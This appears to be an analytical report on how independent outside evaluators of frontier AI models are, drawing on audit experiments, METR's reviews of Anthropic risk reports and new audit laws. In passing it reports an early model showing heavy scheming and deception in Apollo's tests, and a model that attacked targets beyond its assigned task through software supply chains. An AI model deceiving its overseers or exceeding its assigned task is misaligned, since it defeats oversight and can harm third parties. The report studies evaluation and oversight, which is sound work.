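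Oostrom also found that companies do test more effective drugs and choose weaker competitors for comparison, so both of the other explanations for Cochrane's figures are partly right. An effect of sponsorship remained after she accounted for them, and most of it came from selective publication. Trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when she added unpublished trials to the data. Publishing only the best of 27 model variants creates the same problem. The people running the trials may have measured honestly, and replacing them with outsiders would have helped little if the company could still withhold disappointing results.

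From 2005, leading medical journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which made it harder to hide a trial that went badly. The effect of sponsorship was smaller after that, but other practices in medical research changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decrease.

### Financial audits and credit ratings

Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the American energy company Enron, is the best-known example of an examiner that failed while being paid by the company it examined. Koivula and Tlaie recount that Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Enron collapsed in the early 2000s, and thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. The case shows that a paying client can have this effect on an auditor, but not how often it happens, because honest audits don't make the news.

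Credit ratings provide more systematic evidence. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay its debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings given to the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods wouldn't easily explain why the disagreement grew with the money involved.

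Duflo and colleagues also describe a study by Griffin and Tang, from the same year, of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. One team at the agency worked closely with the business side and another monitored ratings. The monitoring team's judgements were more accurate, and differences between the two teams' judgements helped predict which ratings the agency would later lower. Both teams had the same employer, so closeness to the business side probably mattered more than which organisation they belonged to.

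Reputation ought to limit this bias, because a rating is of little use if the agency is known to favour its clients. Duflo and colleagues accept that the incentive to protect a reputation is stronger where a few well-known firms dominate, and in related work they found some sign that more accurate auditors could charge more even in Gujarat. But they point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States had not kept reporting reliably honest without a regulator. How much reputation helps probably depends on who uses the report. A plant in Gujarat mostly needed a document to file, whereas a company that wants to reassure sceptical investors needs an examiner they trust.

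American reforms after the scandals mostly left the choice of examiner with the company. A 2002 law put auditors of public companies under an oversight body and restricted the other services they could sell to those companies. Three former heads of the US financial regulator supported compulsory rotation of auditors, but it did not become law. In 2008 rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront, which makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee over a bad rating, though the client can still choose another agency next time.

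Rotating auditors has a drawback, because each new auditor needs time to learn the client's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for longer than a year when the work is complex. Their suggestion bears directly on the premise about outsiders' knowledge, but they did not measure how much accuracy a newcomer loses.

### How far the comparison carries to AI

Gujarat's limit for soot and dust was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and two teams with the same equipment could measure the same chimney and compare results. There is no comparable measurement of a model's hacking skill, because the score depends on which tasks the testers choose and how well they draw out the model's abilities. If one team reports that a model can't break into a company network and a second team then gets it to do so, the first team may have been biased, less skilled or short of time, or the model may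 have changed between the tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its systems.

This makes it hard to copy the repeat measurements and the pay for accuracy, but both would still work in part, because a success is much easier to verify than a failure. If the second team records how it got the model into the network, others with the same access can try the same steps. Repeat tests could therefore show that an all-clear was wrong, although they could never fully confirm that it was right.

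Interest bias is probably harder to detect in AI because the field has no settled measurement. An AI evaluator could please a developer without reporting anything false, whereas an auditor in Gujarat who wanted to please a plant had to report a false number, which a second visit could expose.

Random assignment also needs examiners who can replace one another. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms worked in the first year of the experiment, all taking the same kinds of sample, and more of them wanted to join the changed system than the researchers could use. AI has few evaluators with comparable skills, and a laboratory that specialises in biology can't simply take over a test for sabotage. Separating payment from the developer's control would be easier. Koivula and Tlaie propose doing this through a common fund that would choose and pay assessors.

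The plant audits also had legal force. A plant that filed no audit risked closure, although roughly 30 per cent of the plants in the study still filed none in a given year. The AI pledges of 2026 were voluntary, so a developer could turn away a randomly assigned evaluator it disliked. The lesson from drug trials is easier to apply, because a developer and an evaluator can register their planned tests and commit to publishing every result without first agreeing on a perfect measure of danger.

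Experiments in other fields are least useful for showing how limited information affects outside evaluators of AI. Pollution auditors needed little more than access to a chimney and a drain. An AI evaluator may need internal records, staff time and a version of the model without its safeguards, and developers often limit what outsiders can see. In a test for dangerous capabilities, too little access or time tends to make the model look safer than it is, so even an impartial evaluator could underestimate the danger, as a developer with a motive to do so might. Measuring the effect of limited access would require comparing outside and in-house tests of the same model.

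## Where outside evaluators and AI developers reached different results

Nobody appears to have run an experiment like Gujarat's on AI models, but in a few published cases a developer and an outsider examined the same model, or the same argument about a model. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are especially useful because METR explains the company's reasoning, its own objections and the terms on which it worked.

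*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees reviewed the report, as did METR (2025), which received drafts with and without the confidential passages. In this first review, METR agreed with the rating. The following March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have improved it in places.

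### A survey of 16 employees

METR was much more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed the part about automated research and development (R&D) in Anthropic's February risk report. The worry is that AI systems could take over the work of researchers and speed up dangerous technologies, including more powerful AI. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe in this way.

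METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic reached that conclusion. The company used AI research as an early indicator for other fields because it was the field its staff understood best. Anthropic reasoned that if Opus 4.6 couldn't replace the company's entry-level researchers, the model couldn't automate research in other fields either. But Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the usual tests of independent work that those tests could no longer rule much out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

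The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 1 per cent had to choose the same answer as one who put it at 45 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, the survey would have shown them unanimously answering "Unlikely".

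Five of the 16 participants at first chose a higher answer than the others. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent, some only after a follow-up, and one gave no clear answer.

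METR also criticised how Anthropic presented the survey to its staff. Anthropic referred to ASL-4, a higher safety level in its policy, in the title, and told employees in the introduction that their answers would be one of the main inputs in deciding whether that level applied. The heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do. Contacting only the employees who had given worrying answers might have had a similar effect, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

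METR treated the wording, the follow-ups and the small sample as minor problems, but the sample size does matter. Even if the 15 people who gave clear answers were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers and all agreed, as many as 18 per cent of the company's researchers could have disagreed, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't narrow an answer that covers everything from 0 to 50 per cent.

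METR had more serious objections to Anthropic's reasoning. Its randomised trials on AI and programmers' productivity had made it doubt that people can judge how much AI affects their work. It also thought Anthropic needed to argue, rather than assume, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields. Anthropic had also considered only full automation, but progress could speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people still chose the direction.

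METR judged the evidence in the section inadequate and said it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on that evidence alone. But it still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and because the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research.

Anthropic couldn't have known how those months would go when it released the model in February. METR's agreement therefore suggests that the company was right about the risk, but not that it had good enough grounds at the time. An evaluator who checks only whether a developer was right would miss cases where it was right for poor reasons.

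The review led to some small corrections. METR prepared a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to revise its report to mention the unanswered question and to call the software improvements "modest". METR also recommended more neutral wording, a larger sample and an answer option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)".

Most of the flaws in the survey made the model look less capable or the evidence look stronger, as one would expect from interest bias. But METR was checking a claim that the risk was low, so it was mainly looking for weaknesses in that claim. A reviewer checking a claim of high risk might have found errors in the other direction. METR also learned about the miscounted answer from Anthropic, which shows how much an outside reviewer can depend on the developer's candour.

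### The reviews of October and November 2026

In its next risk report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk, the danger that a model might pursue aims its developer never intended, from "very low" to "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that the rating for automated R&D stayed at "low", but that the company seemed less sure of it. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

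METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first. In it, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment it knew about would probably do little harm, and that undetected severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour was very unlikely. It also expected its monitoring and other protections to prevent much of the harm if it was wrong.

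In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after feedback and kept all its conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi summed up the outcome as doubts about the method but agreement that the risk was low. Reviewers who see only a written argument can check whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but they must take most of the evidence on trust.

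METR had far more access for its work on automated R&D. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. METR published two documents on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for this kind of risk.

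The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), dealt with how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR used Anthropic's own index, which combines scores from many tests of a model's abilities. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training hadn't caused the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

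These figures do not necessarily contradict what Anthropic said in August, because the two organisations measured different things. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the rise in test scores since October 2025 with the rise before then. For example, if the old pace was 1, the new pace is 1.9, and AI accounts for more than half of the extra 0.9, then AI alone would have raised the pace to between 1.45 and 1.9. This example is simplified, because AI was already helping with research before October 2025.

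METR also had newer evidence. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had recently estimated at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in its own system cards, and that adding the newer internal models brought the figure to about 1.9. Much of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from differences in date and measure rather than from who did the measuring.

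The disagreement about the threshold is harder to dismiss because it concerns models that Anthropic had already assessed. It is also partly a matter of judgement. METR said only that a crossing by July was plausible. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

METR's findings also support its earlier caution about staff surveys. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Part of the difference may be real, since faster work on individual tasks doesn't help much if researchers then have to wait for computing power. But in February Anthropic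 used employees' impressions to argue that the model couldn't do very much, and by autumn similar impressions would have suggested an enormous effect.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted, or removed before publication, most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, say that there had been redactions, and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. It also wrote that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together.

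Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

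It isn't clear which finding would have suited Anthropic best. Evidence that its models were improving twice as fast might worry regulators but attract investors, and the company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, according to Scripps News. METR doesn't seem to have been looking for this result, since thezvi writes that its team hadn't expected substantial acceleration.

### When the model or the software differs

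In other cases the outsider and the developer seemed to disagree but had tested different things. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version of the model for scheming and found so much deception that it advised against releasing that version, either to the public or for use inside the company. Anthropic said that the early version had been far too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had largely fixed this before release, so the version Apollo had warned about was never released. The case shows that outside testing can produce unwelcome advice and that a developer may publish it, but not that Apollo and Anthropic would have disagreed about the final model.

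The software used in a test can make just as much difference. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software ARC Prize uses to compare companies' models, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task.

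OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that its score has almost no room to improve. That fairly describes the higher score but not the lower one. The same outsider produced both scores, so a difference in the testers' interests can't explain the 37-point gap, though a developer's interest can still affect which score it advertises. The lower, standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the higher one is better for judging what Astra can do with software designed for it.

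In tests before Astra's release, the AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task without being asked, which a capability score would not have shown. The institute gave Astra hacking tasks in a simulated environment, with OpenAI's filters for dangerous hacking requests switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an attack of this kind through the supply chain, meaning that it reached its victims by tampering with software they relied on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs.

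The institute's result didn't contradict OpenAI's own rating. OpenAI had already put Astra at the highest level for hacking ability in its policy, while the institute measured how often the model used that ability without being asked. The rates come from simulations with the filters off, so they don't show how often the public version would do this to a real target. OpenAI's own staff later found a similar problem in the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which tended to go beyond its assigned tasks.

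OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to a direct comparison in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of the questions in one test of whether models make up facts, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse, but that o3, another OpenAI model, behaved at least as well as Anthropic's models overall.

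Anthropic found that o3 did well, which is some evidence that a rival can be fair, and neither company simply reported that the other's models were worse. But each had designed its tests while working on its own models, which may have given those models an advantage. Because the companies were testing each other, both also had a reason to be lenient.

### Why these cases can't measure bias

The number of known disagreements is not a reliable measure of how biased developers are, because the public sees only some outside evaluations. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's reviews in May and October, and a developer that expects a bad result can avoid inviting a reviewer at all. METR could tell people that it was working on the May review, so a veto of that one would probably have attracted attention. Disagreement can also seem more common than it is, because agreement seldom makes the news.

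Outsiders may also find problems because they are skilled at it. METR's experience with productivity trials helped it criticise the staff survey, and an Anthropic employee with the same experience might have raised the same objections. According to METR's *Updates*, outsiders who stress-tested the internal systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents found new weaknesses at both companies. This too could reflect skill or a fresh approach as much as independence.

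Anthropic's internal reviewers would make a useful comparison because they looked at the same documents as METR. But for the February report, Anthropic shared its internal review with METR as non-public evidence, so readers can't tell whether the internal reviewers noticed the same problems with the survey or, if they did, whether they failed to persuade their colleagues.

Agreement between an outside evaluator and a developer can also be misleading. METR based its estimate of Anthropic's acceleration partly on the company's own index and interviews with its staff, so METR and Anthropic could both have repeated any error in those sources. Agreement is stronger evidence for a developer's conclusion when the evaluator collects its own data instead of relying on the developer's.

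### What a controlled comparison would look like

Researchers could measure the effect of a tester's interests by giving two teams the same version of a model, the same time and computing power, and the same question. Both teams would write down their methods and thresholds in advance and commit to publishing every result. To separate the effect of an evaluator's interests from that of its skill, the researchers could copy the Gujarat experiment and use only outside evaluators. The developer would choose and pay some of them, while a neutral fund would choose others at random and pay them a fixed fee.

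Researchers comparing outside evaluations with developers' own would also need to vary access. Suppose a model solves 50 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test when a skilled and impartial team has full access to it. The developer's staff, who try less hard to bring out the model's abilities, report 40 per cent. An outside team with only a week and limited access reports 38 per cent. The two published scores would seem to confirm each other, although the developer's interest in a low score had lowered one by 10 percentage points and poor access had lowered the other by 12. Adding an outside team with full access would reveal both errors.

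One model wouldn't be enough, because two equally honest teams will often get different scores. If both teams test every model, the number of models needed to detect an average shift of d points is roughly

7.85 × (s ÷ d)²

where s is the standard deviation of the difference between the teams' scores from one model to the next. The figure 7.85 comes from the usual statistical choices of a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If s is 10 points and the shift is 5 points, researchers would need about 32 models. No developer releases that many major models in a year, so they would probably have to use older models and versions saved during training, or combine results from several developers.

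Reviews of risk reports would be cheaper to study. Researchers could insert known flaws into several old reports, such as a missing answer counted as a "no" or a test too easy to rule anything out. They could give these reports to both company employees and outside reviewers, then count the flaws each group found and the sound passages it wrongly criticised. Giving some reviewers the full reports and others the public versions would show how much redaction reduces the chance of finding a mistake.

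## When an outside evaluation is required

Most outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic agreed to it. The law has begun to change that in a few places. Developers that sign an official code in the European Union promise to let outsiders test their most capable models. In July 2026, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described an Illinois act as the only AI law in the United States that required outside audits. That requirement starts in 2028.

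Which rules apply to a developer depends on where it offers its models, how much it earns and how much computing power it used in training. The American rules described here cover models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. The European threshold is a tenth of that. Developers don't always publish these figures, so outsiders may have to rely on estimates.

### The European code

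The EU's AI Act sets stricter rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, if they pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a model's training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by red teaming, but it doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator.

That requirement comes from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter promise outside evaluations, in addition to their own, of risks such as biological weapons, hacking and loss of control. Evaluators must be independent, know the subject and how to test models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets. The developer must give them enough access and time, and may not store or analyse their test prompts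 and results without permission.

A developer can skip the outside evaluation of a risk in two cases. The first is when the new model is at least as safe, for that risk, as one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer looked for a qualified evaluator early on, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offers too little time or money may get no applicants, so anyone judging a claim to this exemption should ask what terms it offered.

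Signatories report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these developers. They must include any reports from outside evaluators or explain why there are none. The public may see only a summary.

These duties have applied since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

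A signatory that skipped an evaluation it had promised under the code would not be fined for that alone, because the fines are for breaking the Act. But it would have to convince the Commission that it had met the Act's requirements in another way, as developers that never signed must do from the start. Meta declined to sign when the code came out, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

### California, New York and Illinois

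California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their fullest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. California also requires these developers, when releasing a new model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

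Two other California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As first proposed, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, who could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither would have required developers to commission an audit. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, so any bill that hadn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced.

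Illinois went further in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). It applies to developers that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. These developers must hire an independent third party every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

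The auditor checks whether the developer has met the act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, explains any serious departures from the requirements, and discloses its own methods and conflicts of interest. The developer must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but can require it to work on site and restrict note-taking and copying.

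Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, describe what kind of material it removed, and justify the removals as far as it safely can. It must also send the redacted copy to the state attorney general and the emergency management agency. The attorney general can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact it, so a state official who suspects that the developer has hidden something embarrassing may have trouble checking.

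A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A developer that fails to follow its own framework faces the same penalty, so an honest auditor could give the attorney general evidence against the client. The developer therefore has a reason to prefer a lenient auditor and to write a framework that is hard to violate.

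The first audit reports may take some time to appear, because the duty to have a framework starts on the same day as the duty to hire an auditor, and the act sets no deadline for finishing the first report. But large developers must file a disclosure statement with Illinois from January 2027, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. A company missing from the list may still be covered by the law, since it may have failed to file.

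### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would create two kinds of outside examination. One is an annual audit, much like the one in Illinois, for developers that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A company with $60 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over that period would need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois. A company with no revenue would need neither audit, however much it spent.

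Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This organisation would judge whether the developer's framework and other safety work were good enough, whereas an auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. The organisation's review would cover models used only inside the company as well as those released to others.

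The verification organisation would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to tell the organisation how it planned to fix any problems, and would have to publish a redacted report within 30 days. Officials could see the full version and review redactions they thought excessive. Penalties would be up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing access for a month could cost about $30 million.

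The bill also lets the government order extra assessments to reproduce earlier findings. These resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, although the bill doesn't require them to be random or frequent. Developers would still choose their own verifiers from the licensed organisations.

None of this was law in early December 2026. The annual audits would begin a year after the bill passed, and the verification duty a year after the first licensed organisation was ready to take clients. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that one of the bill's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a committee hearing in November. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

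The bill's wording may also change. As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November the bill's other main sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, published an outline that would let stand state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Ten days later, the full text had not come out. The Illinois act already lets developers comply through a federal rule if state officials find it at least as strict, including on audits. A developer that chose this route and broke the federal rule would also break Illinois law.

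### The White House Accord and government testing

The six companies that signed the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 also agreed to have internal controls and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. No court can enforce these promises.

A signatory that ignores the accord mainly risks its reputation and its standing with the government. It faces more legal risk if it falsely claims to have kept a promise. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. The Illinois General Assembly banned materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Under the Illinois rule, a company could face a penalty for inventing an outside evaluation, but not for failing to arrange one.

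Testing by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute has also depended on developers' agreement. The European Commission has stronger powers. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, for instance when a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the AI Act. But the Act doesn't require these models to pass a government test before release.

### Who counts as independent

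| Rule | What makes an examiner independent | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Evaluator is independent and external; qualifications cover skill, security and confidentiality | Developer |
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither side has a financial interest in the other; payment can't depend on the result | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Same as Illinois | Developer |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Licence requires proof of independence from the AI industry; organisation reports its funding | Developer, from licensed organisations |
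| White House Accord | Auditor or evaluator is "independent" and "external" | Developer |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act aren't in the table because they don't require an outside examination.

The Illinois act doesn't define "financial interest". An auditor that owned shares in the developer would clearly have one, but it is less clear whether the term covers a firm that earns large consulting fees from the developer or helps to sell its products. Even with the ban on payment by result, auditors have a reason to please the developer, because a developer that dislikes a report can hire someone else the following year. Gujarat's auditors had the same incentive under the usual system.

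The federal test for verification organisations is broader because it concerns the whole industry. It could exclude an organisation that takes no money from the developer it examines but depends on grants or free computing power from a rival. If officials applied it strictly, the test could also exclude many of the people who know most about these models.

### How one evaluation can pass and fail

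Suppose a developer hires a biology laboratory to spend four weeks testing whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The laboratory is skilled, has full access and holds no shares in the company. Its work could satisfy the EU code for biological risk, though the developer would still need outside evaluations of the other risks. It wouldn't satisfy the Illinois act, because the laboratory didn't check whether the developer follows its own safety framework.

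The developer then hires an audit firm that employs specialists in AI safety. The specialists read internal records, interview staff and confirm that the company ran every test its framework promised before launch. This could meet Illinois's requirement even if no one on the team sent the model a prompt. It wouldn't satisfy the EU code, which requires outsiders to test the model. The White House Accord accepts an auditor or an evaluator, so either an audit or outside testing would seem to be enough.

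### The case against mandates

When Illinois lawmakers debated SB 315, opponents questioned whether anyone could do these audits properly. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state senate, said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. TechNet, a technology trade group, objected that the state would make private actors reach "highly subjective determinations", as CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports.

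Lawmakers responded by requiring auditors to show competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of these models. Capitol News Illinois reports that the amendments also addressed concerns from Anthropic, one of the companies the law is likely to cover. Curran later co-sponsored the bill, and the state's House of Representatives passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). But Illinois doesn't license auditors, so nobody has to approve their qualifications before they start work.

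The Illinois audit avoids some of the difficulty because its scope is fairly narrow. An auditor can establish that a promised test took place before launch without deciding whether it was a good test. The federal verification organisations would have a much harder job, because they would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

Suppose a model's benefits are worth $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $5 billion and the model passes, but at 1 in 400 the expected loss is $12.5 billion and it fails. Current tests probably cannot distinguish between those two probabilities.

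King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the federal approach because it licenses verifiers instead of fixing detailed technical standards in law. The methods could improve without a new act of Congress. Verifiers would have to explain how they would keep their methods up to date, and could lose their licence if the methods became obsolete. This is a good answer to the worry that the law would lock in today's tests, but it doesn't make those tests more accurate. Officials would still have to decide whether an applicant's methods were adequate before granting a licence.

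Supporters also dispute the claim that there are too few auditors. Daniel Didech, the Illinois bill's House sponsor, pointed to a growing number of small specialist firms and to the large international accounting firms. Accounting firms know how to check records and internal controls, which is much of what Illinois requires, but it is less clear that they are ready to judge whether a hacking test brought out everything a model could do. Lawmakers delayed the start from 2027 to 2028, which gives the firms more time to hire specialists.

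A small market could also weaken independence. Only a few developers are large enough to fall under these rules, so an auditor with three such clients might lose a third of its income by upsetting one of them. The federal bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits public programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether there are enough verification organisations and how independent they are.

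Critics may be right that compliance audits will turn into box-ticking. The Illinois auditor mainly checks compliance, and a developer that promises only to "consider appropriate testing" can comply very easily. The auditor can recommend ways to comply better, but the act doesn't require it to judge whether the promised tests are strong enough. Even so, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a shift from making companies document their safety procedures to making them show that the procedures work as intended. An auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company had skipped a test it claimed to have run, which a reader of its published framework couldn't tell.

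## Choosing an evaluator and paying for the work

The laws in Europe and Illinois let the developer choose its evaluator and give little guidance on what would make one independent. Whoever commissions the work therefore has to check for conflicts of interest, preferably before signing a contract. California may make this easier. CNBC reports that its governor signed two bills in September 2026, one creating a framework for private verification bodies and the other a state registry of AI auditors. But being listed won't by itself make an auditor independent of a particular developer.

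### Conflicts to check before signing

| Conflict | How it could bend a result | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership, or a say in governance | The owner can replace managers who publish bad news | Choosing another evaluator |
| Shares held by staff | A harsh report could cost the tester money | Selling the shares, or recusal |
| Other business with the developer | The firm may want to protect a larger contract | Refusing the other business, or disclosing its value |
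| Past or expected employment | A tester may go easy on old colleagues or a future employer | Waiting periods, or recusal |
| Payment that depends on findings | A favourable report pays better | A fixed fee agreed in advance |
| Reliance on one client | Losing that client could close the evaluator | More clients, rotation or pooled funding |
| Need for the developer's goodwill | A critical evaluator may not get the next model | Access agreed for several models, and several evaluators |

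Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest stays out of the decisions it could affect. It is usually more effective than disclosure, because readers of a disclosure learn about a possible bias but not how large it is.

Evaluators recruit from AI companies, so their staff's shareholdings are a common source of conflicts of interest. Koivula and Tlaie point out that former employees usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. A tester who still holds $400,000 of a developer's shares would lose $20,000 if her critical report lowered the price by 5 per cent. Shares in a rival could bias her against the developer.

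An evaluator's other business with a developer can be hard to spot when there is no large contract. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is an obvious case. A less obvious one is that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used Docent, Transluce's software for analysing how AI agents behave. Even if a developer pays nothing for such a tool, the evaluator may want to keep that developer as a user.

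People who evaluate an AI company can have a conflict of interest if they are seeking a job there or recently left one. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, cites METR's disclosure that one person working on its autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there. He also found that a researcher who had recently left OpenAI contributed to a METR report covering that company. Neither tie proves that a finding changed. The journal PNAS asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, and an evaluator could easily ask its contributors the same.

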